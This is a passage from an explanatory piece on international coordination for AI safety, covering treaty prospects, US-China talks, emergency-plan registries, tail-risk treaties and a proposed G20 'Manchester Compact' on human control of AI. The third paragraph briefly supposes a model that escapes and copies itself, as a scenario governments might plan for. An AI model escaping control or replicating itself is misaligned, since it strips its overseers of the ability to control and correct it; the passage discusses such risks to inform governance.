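Few observers expect a complete treaty soon. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers binding coordination on many aspects of AI nearly impossible at present, although governments might reach limited deals in narrow areas. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China (Ferguson 2026). Chatham House thinks a crisis may be needed to prompt coordination, as when the Chernobyl accident led to new nuclear safety rules, and recommends preparing for such a crisis.

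Dean Ball, who signed the petition after joining OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start preparing. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their existing talks on AI to write guidelines for rapid progress and prepare ways to verify them. Neither government would have to promise a pause before it knew whether it could verify one.

Changes of leadership may also make agreements possible. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty can lead rivals to make agreements they had avoided. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may put them in writing and add light monitoring, while those that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive inspection. If she is right, having inspection tools ready before leadership changes could matter a great deal.

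Governments and companies could also exchange emergency plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which each would state in advance what it would do if, say, a model escaped and copied itself. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Participants might also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Without some penalty of this kind, rivals could read a company's plan but would have little reason to believe it.

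Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", whose obligations would increase quickly when early warning signs appeared. Governments might accept strict rules more readily if those rules applied only after an agreed signal. But the signal would have to be hard to dispute, or governments would argue about whether it had appeared. Rhodes and Kemp also found that existing treaties on catastrophic risks often lack clear means of enforcement.

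The next large attempt at an agreement may come from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in November 2026 that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

If each government publishes its own promises and faces no penalty for breaking them, the compact will work much like the Paris Agreement. Independent checks could make it stronger if inspectors could examine the most capable models before release. Members could also follow the Montreal Protocol's example by selling advanced AI chips only to countries that accept the checks. That would give many governments a reason to join, but it would have less influence on China, which is developing its own chips, or on the United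 States, whose companies design most of the best ones.
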